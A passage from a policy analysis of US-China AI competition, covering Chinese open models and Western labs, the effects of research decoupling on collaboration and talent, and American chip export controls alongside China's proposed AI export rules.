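The largest labs do not appear to lack incentives to do expensive research, despite the opposing argument that Chinese developers weaken those incentives by copying or undercutting it. If this effect were already strong, investment should have fallen after R1, but forecasts put the five largest technology firms' capital spending 65% higher in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue also reached $65 billion while it was accusing Chinese labs of distilling its models on a huge scale. However, investors might have spent even more without Chinese competition, and much of the money buys data centres that serve existing models.

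The damage is easier to see among smaller Western developers, which can rarely match OpenAI at the frontier and must compete below it with free models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Poolside had presented its open Laguna model as a Western answer to these competitors. In a letter to investors, it predicted that open models would make human-level ability a commodity, with little profit for anyone. Poolside blamed its retreat on the cost of chips, but investors will not pay for a $2 billion cluster if they expect the models it produces to compete with free ones.

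Chinese entry may therefore have reduced entry elsewhere. Without it, some mid-sized American and European labs might have survived, and the market might have had at least as many developers. But it would probably have had fewer open models, because those labs would have faced less pressure to give theirs away.

### The case for national champions

If leading models need ever larger computing clusters, a country with several underfunded labs might do better to combine them. The German and Canadian governments backed the Cohere merger, and Germany plans to be a major customer. According to Sacra, Cohere began a funding round of up to 7 billion Canadian dollars in October 2026, with the Canadian government among the investors. Cohere could hardly have sought as much a year earlier, when investors valued the whole company at about US$7 billion.

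However, the merger adds more to sales than to research. Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build the largest models, and its contracts with German public bodies were one of its main attractions. Other governments' programmes are much smaller. South Korea's costs about $390 million, less than a thousandth of what the five American firms were expected to invest in 2026. That is enough to develop models that work well in Korean, but not enough to compete at the frontier.

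SpaceX is a better example of what a company can gain from size. The merger and the Cursor purchase gave it a lab, a popular coding product and a very large supply of chips. Yet SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and Google, which suggests that it cannot use that compute as profitably itself. A separate lab with a good model and a rented data centre can still compete, as Anthropic does.

China's experience gives little support for choosing national champions in advance. In 2017 its science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to lead national AI projects. Alibaba became a leading model developer, but so did DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. None of those three was on the list, and DeepSeek and Moonshot did not yet exist.

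### What different measures of innovation support

The three cases partly rest on different meanings of innovation.

| Measure | Case it favours | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of new developers | Chinese firms keep the market contestable | It does not count labs that never started because free models already existed |
| Quality of the best model | Large, well-funded labs drive progress | Tests measure ability, not how many people can afford it |
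| Price for a given quality | Chinese firms discipline the leaders | Prices may be below cost, and American firms also cut them |
| Variety of models | Many independent developers | Several models can share one base or one method |
| New methods | Both large labs and small entrants | Closed labs keep many of their methods secret |

The large American labs still make the strongest models. Removing every Chinese developer would therefore not directly have lowered the best performance available in late 2026, but it would have raised the cost of getting most of that performance.

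The count of 453 models overstates their variety, because many are versions or sizes of the same model. Separate products can also share a base model, as Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's model do. Nearly all the leading language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. If that design reached a limit, 47 developers might be stuck at the same point.

New methods are the closest measure of what Schumpeter and Arrow disagreed about, but they are also the hardest to count. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper describing its own training method. OpenAI had the money to try the idea early, and DeepSeek's paper let far more researchers build on it.

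## What reduced collaboration costs

DeepSeek's paper on R1 could help American researchers because no restrictions kept them from reading it. Running joint projects and moving staff or products between the two countries is harder now than before 2018, when the American government began investigating scientists' ties to China. Economists have measured the harm to scientific research fairly well, but estimates for the wider economy depend much more on assumptions.

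### Joint research

American and Chinese collaboration on critical technologies grew for decades, peaked in 2019 and then fell, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. The United States was still China's largest partner after the fall. In AI, the number of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew only 2.1% in 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which cites those figures, links a later drop in international machine-learning papers to weaker US-China collaboration.

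*China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2023) uses a database of more than 5 million AI papers to test whether joint papers are better. A paper counts as joint if its last author, usually the head of the laboratory, worked in one country and at least one co-author worked in the other. The study compares joint papers with others from the same year, with the same number of authors and a last author at the same institution. The table gives average citations in the two years after publication, for papers from 2015 to 2018.

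| Where the last author worked | With a co-author from the other country | Without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.69 | 8.61 | +59% |
| China | 9.52 | 6.16 | +55% |

Before 2015, American-led papers showed no clear gain from Chinese co-authors.

Joint papers may do better simply because better researchers write them. Suppose strong researchers at a university get 14 citations per paper and the others get 6, whoever they work with. Strong researchers write 80% of the joint papers and 45% of the rest:

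Joint papers: 0.80 × 14 + 0.20 × 6 = 12.4

Other papers: 0.45 × 14 + 0.55 × 6 = 9.6

Joint papers then get 29% more citations even though collaboration adds nothing.

AlShebli and colleagues tested other explanations for the gain. It remained when they compared papers with the same last author, so better laboratory heads do not explain it, though a laboratory head may save the best ideas and students for foreign partners. They also considered whether the time difference makes teams drop weak projects. If it did, joint papers by South Koreans and Canadians should have shown a similar gain, but they did not. That test had only 272 joint papers, enough to make a gain of over 50% unlikely but not to exclude a small one.

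Joint papers also have readers in two countries, which could bring them more citations. AlShebli and colleagues still found a gain after excluding citations from the lead author's own country, but they kept those from the partner's country, where the extra readers would be. The 55% to 59% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on what collaboration adds than to an estimate of it.

Even at the upper limit, the national loss would be modest. Americans helped write under 12% of China's AI papers, according to *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023), and Chinese authors wrote more than 70% without any foreign partner. If collaboration adds 55% to the citations of 12% of papers, and Chinese authors would write just as many papers without it, ending it would cut China's total citations by about 6%.

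### What the investigations of 2018 did

Stronger evidence comes from a sudden change in American policy. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding or posts. The same year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in 2022.

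Researchers compared scientists who had ties to the other country with scientists whose foreign ties were elsewhere, before and after 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second group's change from the first group's, which removes anything that affected both equally. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) applied it to American life scientists, and *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Chinese scientists in many fields. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked at American scientists' grants.

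| Study | Scientists exposed to the change | Comparison group | Effect on the exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 Americans with a co-author in China | 78,086 with co-authors in other foreign countries | 2.1% fewer papers; 10.1% fewer citations |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 Chinese who relied on American co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European ones | 6% fewer citations; 9% fewer papers in top journals |
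| Li and colleagues | 6,926 Americans with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less federal funding |

The American estimate is fairly solid. The life scientists with Chinese ties had published about twice as many papers as the comparison group, but the result held when Jia and colleagues weighted the groups to make them alike. The decline also began in 2019, before the pandemic, which could have hurt people with Chinese partners more than others. It was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese partners. Scientists told the researchers they had lost funding and Chinese students, and had become reluctant to start projects with colleagues in China.

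The affected Chinese scientists found new co-authors as often as before, but the replacements had weaker publication records. The most productive scientists lost the most. Aghion and colleagues estimate that Chinese researchers published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, when they would otherwise have published 72,000, and that their total output was only 4% lower. The shortfall of 12,000 is a rough figure because it extends an effect measured on a selected group to every lost American collaboration. Despite the shortfall, China's output of top papers kept growing.

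Of the three studies, the one by Li and colleagues is the most relevant to AI because it includes computing, though none of them isolates AI. By the end of 2021, 8% of the exposed scientists had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others, and the losses were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and physics. Many scientists moved to new topics, which protected their funding in less sensitive fields but not in the most sensitive ones. Company researchers, who do much of the leading work in AI, rarely depend on federal grants, so the effect on them was probably smaller.

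### Talent

The United States has kept most of the Chinese AI researchers it already had. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

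But fewer newcomers may be arriving. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors who worked at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 53.5% had worked and studied only in China.

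Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, which seems to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's figure of ten in 100 for the Carnegie Endowment. The figures differ because Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in America in 2019, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Neither figure is the return rate for all Chinese researchers who go abroad.

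A few returnees can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, where he became chief AI scientist. Such departures are a loss to the United States, but not always to the world. Anysphere, an American company, could not have built its coding model on Moonshot's Kimi if Yang had stayed in the United States.

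Scientists who move between the two countries also create collaboration. In the AlShebli data, AI scientists who had moved from America to China wrote about 54% of their later papers with American co-authors, compared with 3% for similar scientists who had not moved. Much of this reflects friendships and shared projects that began before the move. The rate fell from 57% to 36% in the decade after the move, while for scientists who had moved from China to America, it rose from 45% to 51%.

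Both governments have made it harder for researchers to move between the two countries. Since 2020, the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025 it put a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the main work visa for engineers of any nationality. Sheehan and Zhuang also describe long delays in visa renewals, and cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of Chinese university researchers in America felt racially profiled by the government. In China, DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports in 2025. By July 2026 China had extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private firms, according to a headline that accompanied The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). It is uncertain how much collaboration these limits have prevented, because publication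 records can't show the work people would have started together if they had travelled.

### Published methods

Ideas can still spread between the two countries when researchers cannot travel between them. In 2017, OpenAI researchers published a reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It scores a model's answer and compares the score with the one a second model, the critic, predicted. For a large language model, the critic can take up as much memory as the model itself.

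In February 2024, DeepSeek published a variant that needs no critic, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a value relative to the rest of the group:

value = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

GRPO, a Chinese adaptation of an American training method, takes less compute than the original. It rates each answer by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. If one answer in four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, and in 2025 the American company Nvidia used it to train the largest of its Llama-Nemotron models.

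Without DeepSeek, Nvidia would probably not have waited long for a similar method, because researchers at Cohere proposed another one without a critic in the same month. Blocking one paper may therefore cause a few months' delay or some repeated work, but these losses add up if a whole field is blocked. Company secrecy, such as OpenAI's over o1, has a similar effect even between developers in the same country.

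Chinese researchers now seem to draw less on American work. Aghion and colleagues describe a study in which Flynn and co-authors found that Chinese authors cited American research less after the China Initiative began, while Americans cited Chinese research as much as before. Citations are an imperfect measure, because people can use a method without citing it or cite papers they barely used.

Conferences have stayed mostly open. In March 2026, NeurIPS published rules that effectively barred papers from organisations under a wide range of US sanctions, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. China's largest association of scientists and engineers announced a boycott that week, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. The organisers then apologised. NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026) explains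 that they had linked to a broader list than the law required, and that the corrected policy matches that of earlier years. The narrower sanctions list still applies, as The Transmitter notes. In 2019, the engineering association IEEE similarly barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers, then reversed the decision within days.

### The wider economy

In 2021, Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that much deeper technological fragmentation could cost many economies about 5% of GDP. They combined the effects of less high-tech trade, of workers and capital moving into less productive industries, and of slower learning from abroad.

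In a 2022 working paper for the World Trade Organization (WTO), Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers simulated a world split into western and eastern blocs according to countries' foreign policies, with trade between the blocs made so expensive that it almost stopped. Welfare, roughly what people can afford to consume, fell by up to 12% in the worst-hit regions. Poorer regions lost the most because they had the most to learn from richer ones.

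The size of the loss depends mainly on how much countries learn through trade. In the WTO model, firms get ideas from their suppliers, so a country that loses its most advanced suppliers also improves more slowly. When Góes and Bekkers removed this effect, the losses were much smaller. A simplified calculation shows why. In many standard trade models, the loss from buying less abroad is:

loss = 1 − (domestic share before ÷ domestic share after)^(1/elasticity)

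The domestic share is the part of a country's spending that goes to its own products, and the elasticity measures how easily buyers replace foreign goods. If the share rises from 85% to 88% and the elasticity is 5, the country loses about 0.7% of its income. If separation also slows learning enough to reduce productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year, the country loses another 2% after 20 years. With the same change in trade, a reduction of 0.3 points a year raises that additional loss to 6%.

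That assumption is questionable for AI, and the losses could be smaller or larger than estimated. A Chinese engineer can read a Google paper or download an American open-weight model even if the two countries trade nothing, so cutting trade may slow learning less than it does in the models. But AI may spread to so many industries that a delay does more economic damage than past experience suggests. Neither model describes the present controls, which cover chips and some technology and leave most trade alone, so the 5% and 12% figures are best read as warnings about a far more complete split.

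### What users pay

If the House committees' concern about Chinese models led to a ban, it would raise costs for American start-ups. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, describes Lindy.ai, a San Francisco company that sells AI assistants. By mid-2026, the company was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of over two dozen employees. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told the American broadcaster NPR that switching to DeepSeek-V4 had cut the cost of running its AI to a tenth.

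Suppose a similar start-up spends $300,000 a year running DeepSeek and has to stop. In the table, only the tenfold price comes from Lindy's experience, and the other two figures are assumptions.

| Replacement | Price relative to DeepSeek | New yearly bill | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American open-weight model | 1.5 times | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Cheap American closed model | 3 times | $900,000 | $600,000 |
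| Leading American closed model | 10 times | $3,000,000 | $2,700,000 |

The start-up would also have to rewrite prompts and test the new model. If that took two engineers three months, at $20,000 a month each, it would add $120,000. A company that was content with DeepSeek probably doesn't need the best model for most of its work, so an extra $150,000 to $600,000 a year is more plausible than $2.7 million. That could still pay for one to three more employees.

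Beijing Review has an interest in making restrictions look expensive, and one founder's savings do not represent every user's. The article also connects Lindy's story to an October order that removes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, but that order does not apply to private start-ups. Still, some Americans share the worry. In July, 179 American founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones.

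Companies would face this cost at once only if Washington banned use of the models, since a Chinese ban on new releases would not affect weights that companies already had.

### What separation protects

The benefit American officials stress most is slowing the spread of technology to China's military. In a working-paper version of their study, Jia and colleagues cite research by Stoff and Tiffert, who found American institutions publishing with Chinese partners affiliated with the military, some of them on the Entity List. Anyone can read a published paper, so ending such work mainly protects the unpublished know-how that co-authors share. The resulting delay is hard to measure, so critics and supporters both have to guess at it.

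A narrow rule would better balance security against harm to research. The NIH's disclosed cases involved 214 scientists by July 2021, yet citations fell across a group of 35,140 researchers with Chinese ties, most of whom had done nothing to attract an investigation. A rule aimed at military laboratories could keep much of the security benefit without frightening other researchers.

Separation can also reduce dependence. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two strongest models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, and customers around the world lost access overnight. People using models developed in their own countries were unaffected, but so were companies running downloaded foreign weights. Open models can therefore reduce dependence without separation.

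Another benefit is a better return on research. In the earlier example of an invention that stays useful for 12 months, a barrier that delays copying from six months to nine raises the inventor's income from 200 to 300. But if the inventor also loses a third of its customers because of the barrier, its income falls back to 200. Defences against distillation therefore protect returns more efficiently than a general split, because they delay copying without closing markets. Limits on joint papers and student visas do little to protect returns, since companies rarely put their secrets in joint papers.

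Separate research communities may also try different things. Five labs that shared one method had a 39% chance of a breakthrough in the earlier example, where a method was sound 40% of the time and each lab got a sound one to work half the time. If three American labs use that method and two Chinese labs use an independent one that is just as promising, the chance rises:

1 − (1 − 0.40 × 0.875) × (1 − 0.40 × 0.75) ≈ 55%

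There is some evidence in AI that separation leads to more varied approaches, because the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers towards efficient designs. But labs can also choose different methods without being separated, and both countries' leading models still use the transformer. The world gets the full benefit of variety only if the successful side publishes what it found, so a complete separation might produce more approaches but leave each country with only its own.

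### Whether isolation has produced Chinese substitutes

Isolation has sped up some Chinese substitutes, mainly where a local product was nearly ready. Within days of OpenAI's move to block API access from China in mid-2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu offered OpenAI's customers free tokens or help switching. Huawei launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in 2019, months after American restrictions cut it off from Google's Android services.

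Chips have been harder. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China, which surprised many people in Washington. Yet in 2026 Chinese developers were still short of compute and looking for engineers who knew Nvidia's chips. Beijing had set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls, so it would have pursued domestic chips anyway. But the controls increased demand for them. When Chinese labs could buy Nvidia's best processors, they had little reason to accept weaker local ones. Now their orders help pay for the next local version.

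The evidence suggests that China's research talent is the result of changes that began before collaboration declined. DeepSeek's Chinese-trained researchers came from universities that China had been expanding for decades, and the share of DeepSeek's researchers with purely Chinese careers was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2025.

A substitute usually costs its users more or works less well at first. China remains at that disadvantage for as long as the substitute lags behind. If the substitute catches up, American sellers may not win those customers back when the restrictions end.

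## The controls each government has put around its AI industry

The American government mainly restricts Chinese developers' access to chips, chipmaking equipment, rented computing power and investment, while the Chinese government mainly restricts what can leave China, including technology, companies and staff. The American government also cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two strongest models for less than three weeks in June 2026, and China's proposed rules would require a licence to export some large models. Neither government's controls do much to limit the spread of published model weights.

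### Chips sold to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the chip controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a licence for American goods, software and technology sent abroad, and for some foreign products made with American technology. The power over foreign products matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips.

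On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The first limits applied only to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 chips, kept most of their arithmetic speed, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. They appeared within months, according to Rhodium Group's *All In*.

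BIS closed this gap a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the connection test and used a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. A second measure divides TPP by the area of the chip, which stops sellers from getting around the limit with many small, dense chips.

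| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Free until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | BIS began considering licences in January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Too powerful for the January 2026 policy |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits. It computes slowly but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024, BIS added a control on high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this memory critical for AI. The control makes it harder for Huawei and other Chinese firms to build their own chips, but it did not stop sales of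 the H20, which has the memory built in.

The Trump administration tightened the controls and later loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and began to judge applications case by case. These chips include the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

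BIS set out the conditions of the 2026 policy in the Federal Register. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The seller must show that American buyers will not have to wait longer as a result, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that banned organisations cannot use the chips remotely. The first two conditions protect American supply but do little to limit what a Chinese lab can train, because half of American sales of a popular chip could still be several hundred thousand units.

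Beijing has also restricted purchases of American chips, so an American export licence does not guarantee a sale. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Later that year, the government reportedly required new state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips.

### Chips rented abroad

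Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. BIS wrote in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 briefing from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese lab even though shipping the same chips to Beijing required a licence.

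The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule requires a licence for the chips and does not treat renting out a computer as an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or changes what they are used for in another country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly likely, so a seller cannot avoid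 the rule by not asking questions. BIS reviews applications case by case.

"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, Morrison Foerster explains. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so its cluster was 2.7 times the 760-chip limit. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 760 chips could complete in about 3,700 hours, or about five months. A Chinese lab can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to reproduce a leading model from late 2024, but today's leading models need far more computing power.

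To reduce the risk of chips being diverted to China, the rule also requires a licence to export them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they go to a company with headquarters in the United States. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it must still follow the rule on Chinese customers there. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules.

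Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Those claims worry operators because many of them could have relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions.

The rule also requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. It removes some ways of showing that a chip is not for a data centre when the chip's designer has a parent company in a restricted country. Without this restriction, a Chinese company could set up a design firm in a third country and use it to order chips from a Taiwanese factory.

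The rule has several gaps:

- It covers exports and changes of use abroad, so on its wording it does not reach chips that have never left the United States.
- BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. ByteDance could benefit, since TikTok depends on one. The same kind of chip can also train a language model, so inspectors would have to check what the customer runs.
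- BIS adds together data centres that work as one through a network, but not separate ones. Training needs the chips to exchange data constantly, which makes separate sites a poor way around the limit. Serving users does not, so a developer could answer customers from several unconnected sites.

### The June order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). American law has long treated giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export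 order can apply to foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

The order stretched the usual meaning of "export", because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. Wiley describes BIS's earlier position that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it remotely on an American server, provided that they cannot download it. BIS has not replaced that position with a general rule for hosted models, though the November rule narrows it for chips in data centres abroad.

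On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A few days earlier, the department had let it restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of users. On 1 July, Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to customers around the world, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Accounts of how the order ended differ over which models came back. *Fable's Return and Fallout* says both did, but describes general customer access, through Anthropic's own API, coding tool and other platforms, only for Fable 5. Customers had gone without Fable 5 for 19 days, which explains why some articles say two weeks and others three.

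The order is no longer in force, but the government could issue another. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A lab that can separate American users from foreign ones could at least keep serving the Americans.

### Why published weights are hard to control

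The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried a general control on model weights once. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but did not cover published weights. BIS later rescinded most of the rule, including the control on weights. The United States now has no standing licence requirement written for model weights, although the June order shows that it can impose one on a single company by letter.

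American export controls leave out published weights because they generally do not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. A government could change that rule, but it would still struggle to control weights that have already spread. Even Kimi K3's weights fit on an ordinary hard drive, and once thousands of people in dozens of countries have copies, requiring the original developer to get a licence does not affect those copies.

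Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points. One is before publication, when the developer can still withhold the weights. Another is the hardware, because even an efficient model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs a room full of expensive chips to serve many users. Chip controls therefore limit large-scale use, but they do much less to stop a small group that needs only one copy of the model for a cyberattack and can rent a few machines for a day.

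### Chinese models in the United States

The United States has no general ban on Chinese models, so Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere could lawfully build products on them. The restrictions apply mainly to government computers. Texas barred DeepSeek from state devices in January 2025, and other states followed. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models, and the October 2026 order covers civilian federal agencies.

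A procurement ban that names a company is easy to enforce against that company's app but harder to apply to other companies' products built on its models. Anysphere, an American company, built Composer 2 on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so an official who searched a list of approved software for Chinese companies would not find it. To close this gap, a ban would have to cover the origin of a product's base model and require sellers to disclose it.

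The Entity List is even less suited to keeping Chinese models out, because it restricts exports to a listed organisation but doesn't restrict buying from one. In 2025 the Commerce Department added dozens of Chinese technology firms to the list. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government would not let adversaries use American technology "to bolster their own militaries", TechSpot reported. Z.ai, which was added that January, still developed GLM-5.3, and Amazon can sell the model on its cloud. The listing probably made chips harder for Z.ai to get, but they remained available to rent for nearly two years afterwards.

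The government could go further with powers it already has. The Commerce Department used its rules on foreign technology in American supply chains to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and to restrict Chinese software in cars in 2025. It could use the same rules to ban Chinese AI services. Published weights would be harder to ban, because the emergency powers behind those rules do not cover imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Courts would have to decide whether a file of 2.8 trillion numbers counts as informational material or as ordinary software.

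Data rules already affect some ways of using Chinese models. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to Chinese companies. A health company that sent patient records to a Chinese developer's API could break that rule. But if it ran the developer's published weights on its own servers, no data would reach the developer.

Several bills in the current Congress would extend the controls. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology directly, rather than through rules on the chips, as the November rule does. The Chip Security Act would require ways to verify the location of exported chips. The No Adversarial AI Act would generally keep AI from China and other named countries out of federal agencies, whichever company made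 it.

American models face a much firmer barrier in China. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell there anyway, so the effect of the rules is hard to separate from that of the companies' own decisions.

### China's Announcement No. 48

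China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The July 2025 version, which Georgetown University's CSET has translated, added battery manufacturing. Other laws set out how officials decide on licence applications.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* [Announcement No. 48], 2026). The legal basis is the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on importing and exporting technology. The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern medicine and solar power.

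Across all three fields, the ministries would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26. Besides AI that writes malicious code, the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, which could affect GLM-5.3, a model far better known for its hacking ability than for its size.

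The thresholds for large models are in an annex. News reports said a model counts as large if it reaches 10^26 FLOP of training or two trillion parameters, or meets a third test. If those figures are right, Kimi K3 would exceed the parameter limit, while DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2 would be far below it. A parameter limit is easy to check but also easy to avoid, since a developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and train it for longer.

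The way a company exports a restricted model matters as much as the model's size. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The answers imply the following treatment:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
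| As a light version that runs on a phone or similar device | Outside the controls |
| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| From weights that the developer is about to publish | Licence needed, but nearly automatic |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, with a nearly automatic one available |
| As a copy installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence needed |

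A developer would therefore find it easier to give a model to everyone than to install it privately for one bank in Singapore. That would do little to keep technology secret, so Beijing may want foreigners to use Chinese open models and mainly want to supervise private transfers, which are also the most likely to involve engineers, training methods and help adapting the model. Even when a licence is nearly automatic, the ministry learns what a company is about to publish and has a chance to object.

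The ministries took comments until 15 November, and there was no sign of a final list by early December. That does not mean companies are free to ignore the proposal. A temporary duty to register took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final list comes into force. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must tell the ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price. The duty applies to:

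- selling ownership of a technology to someone abroad;
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad;
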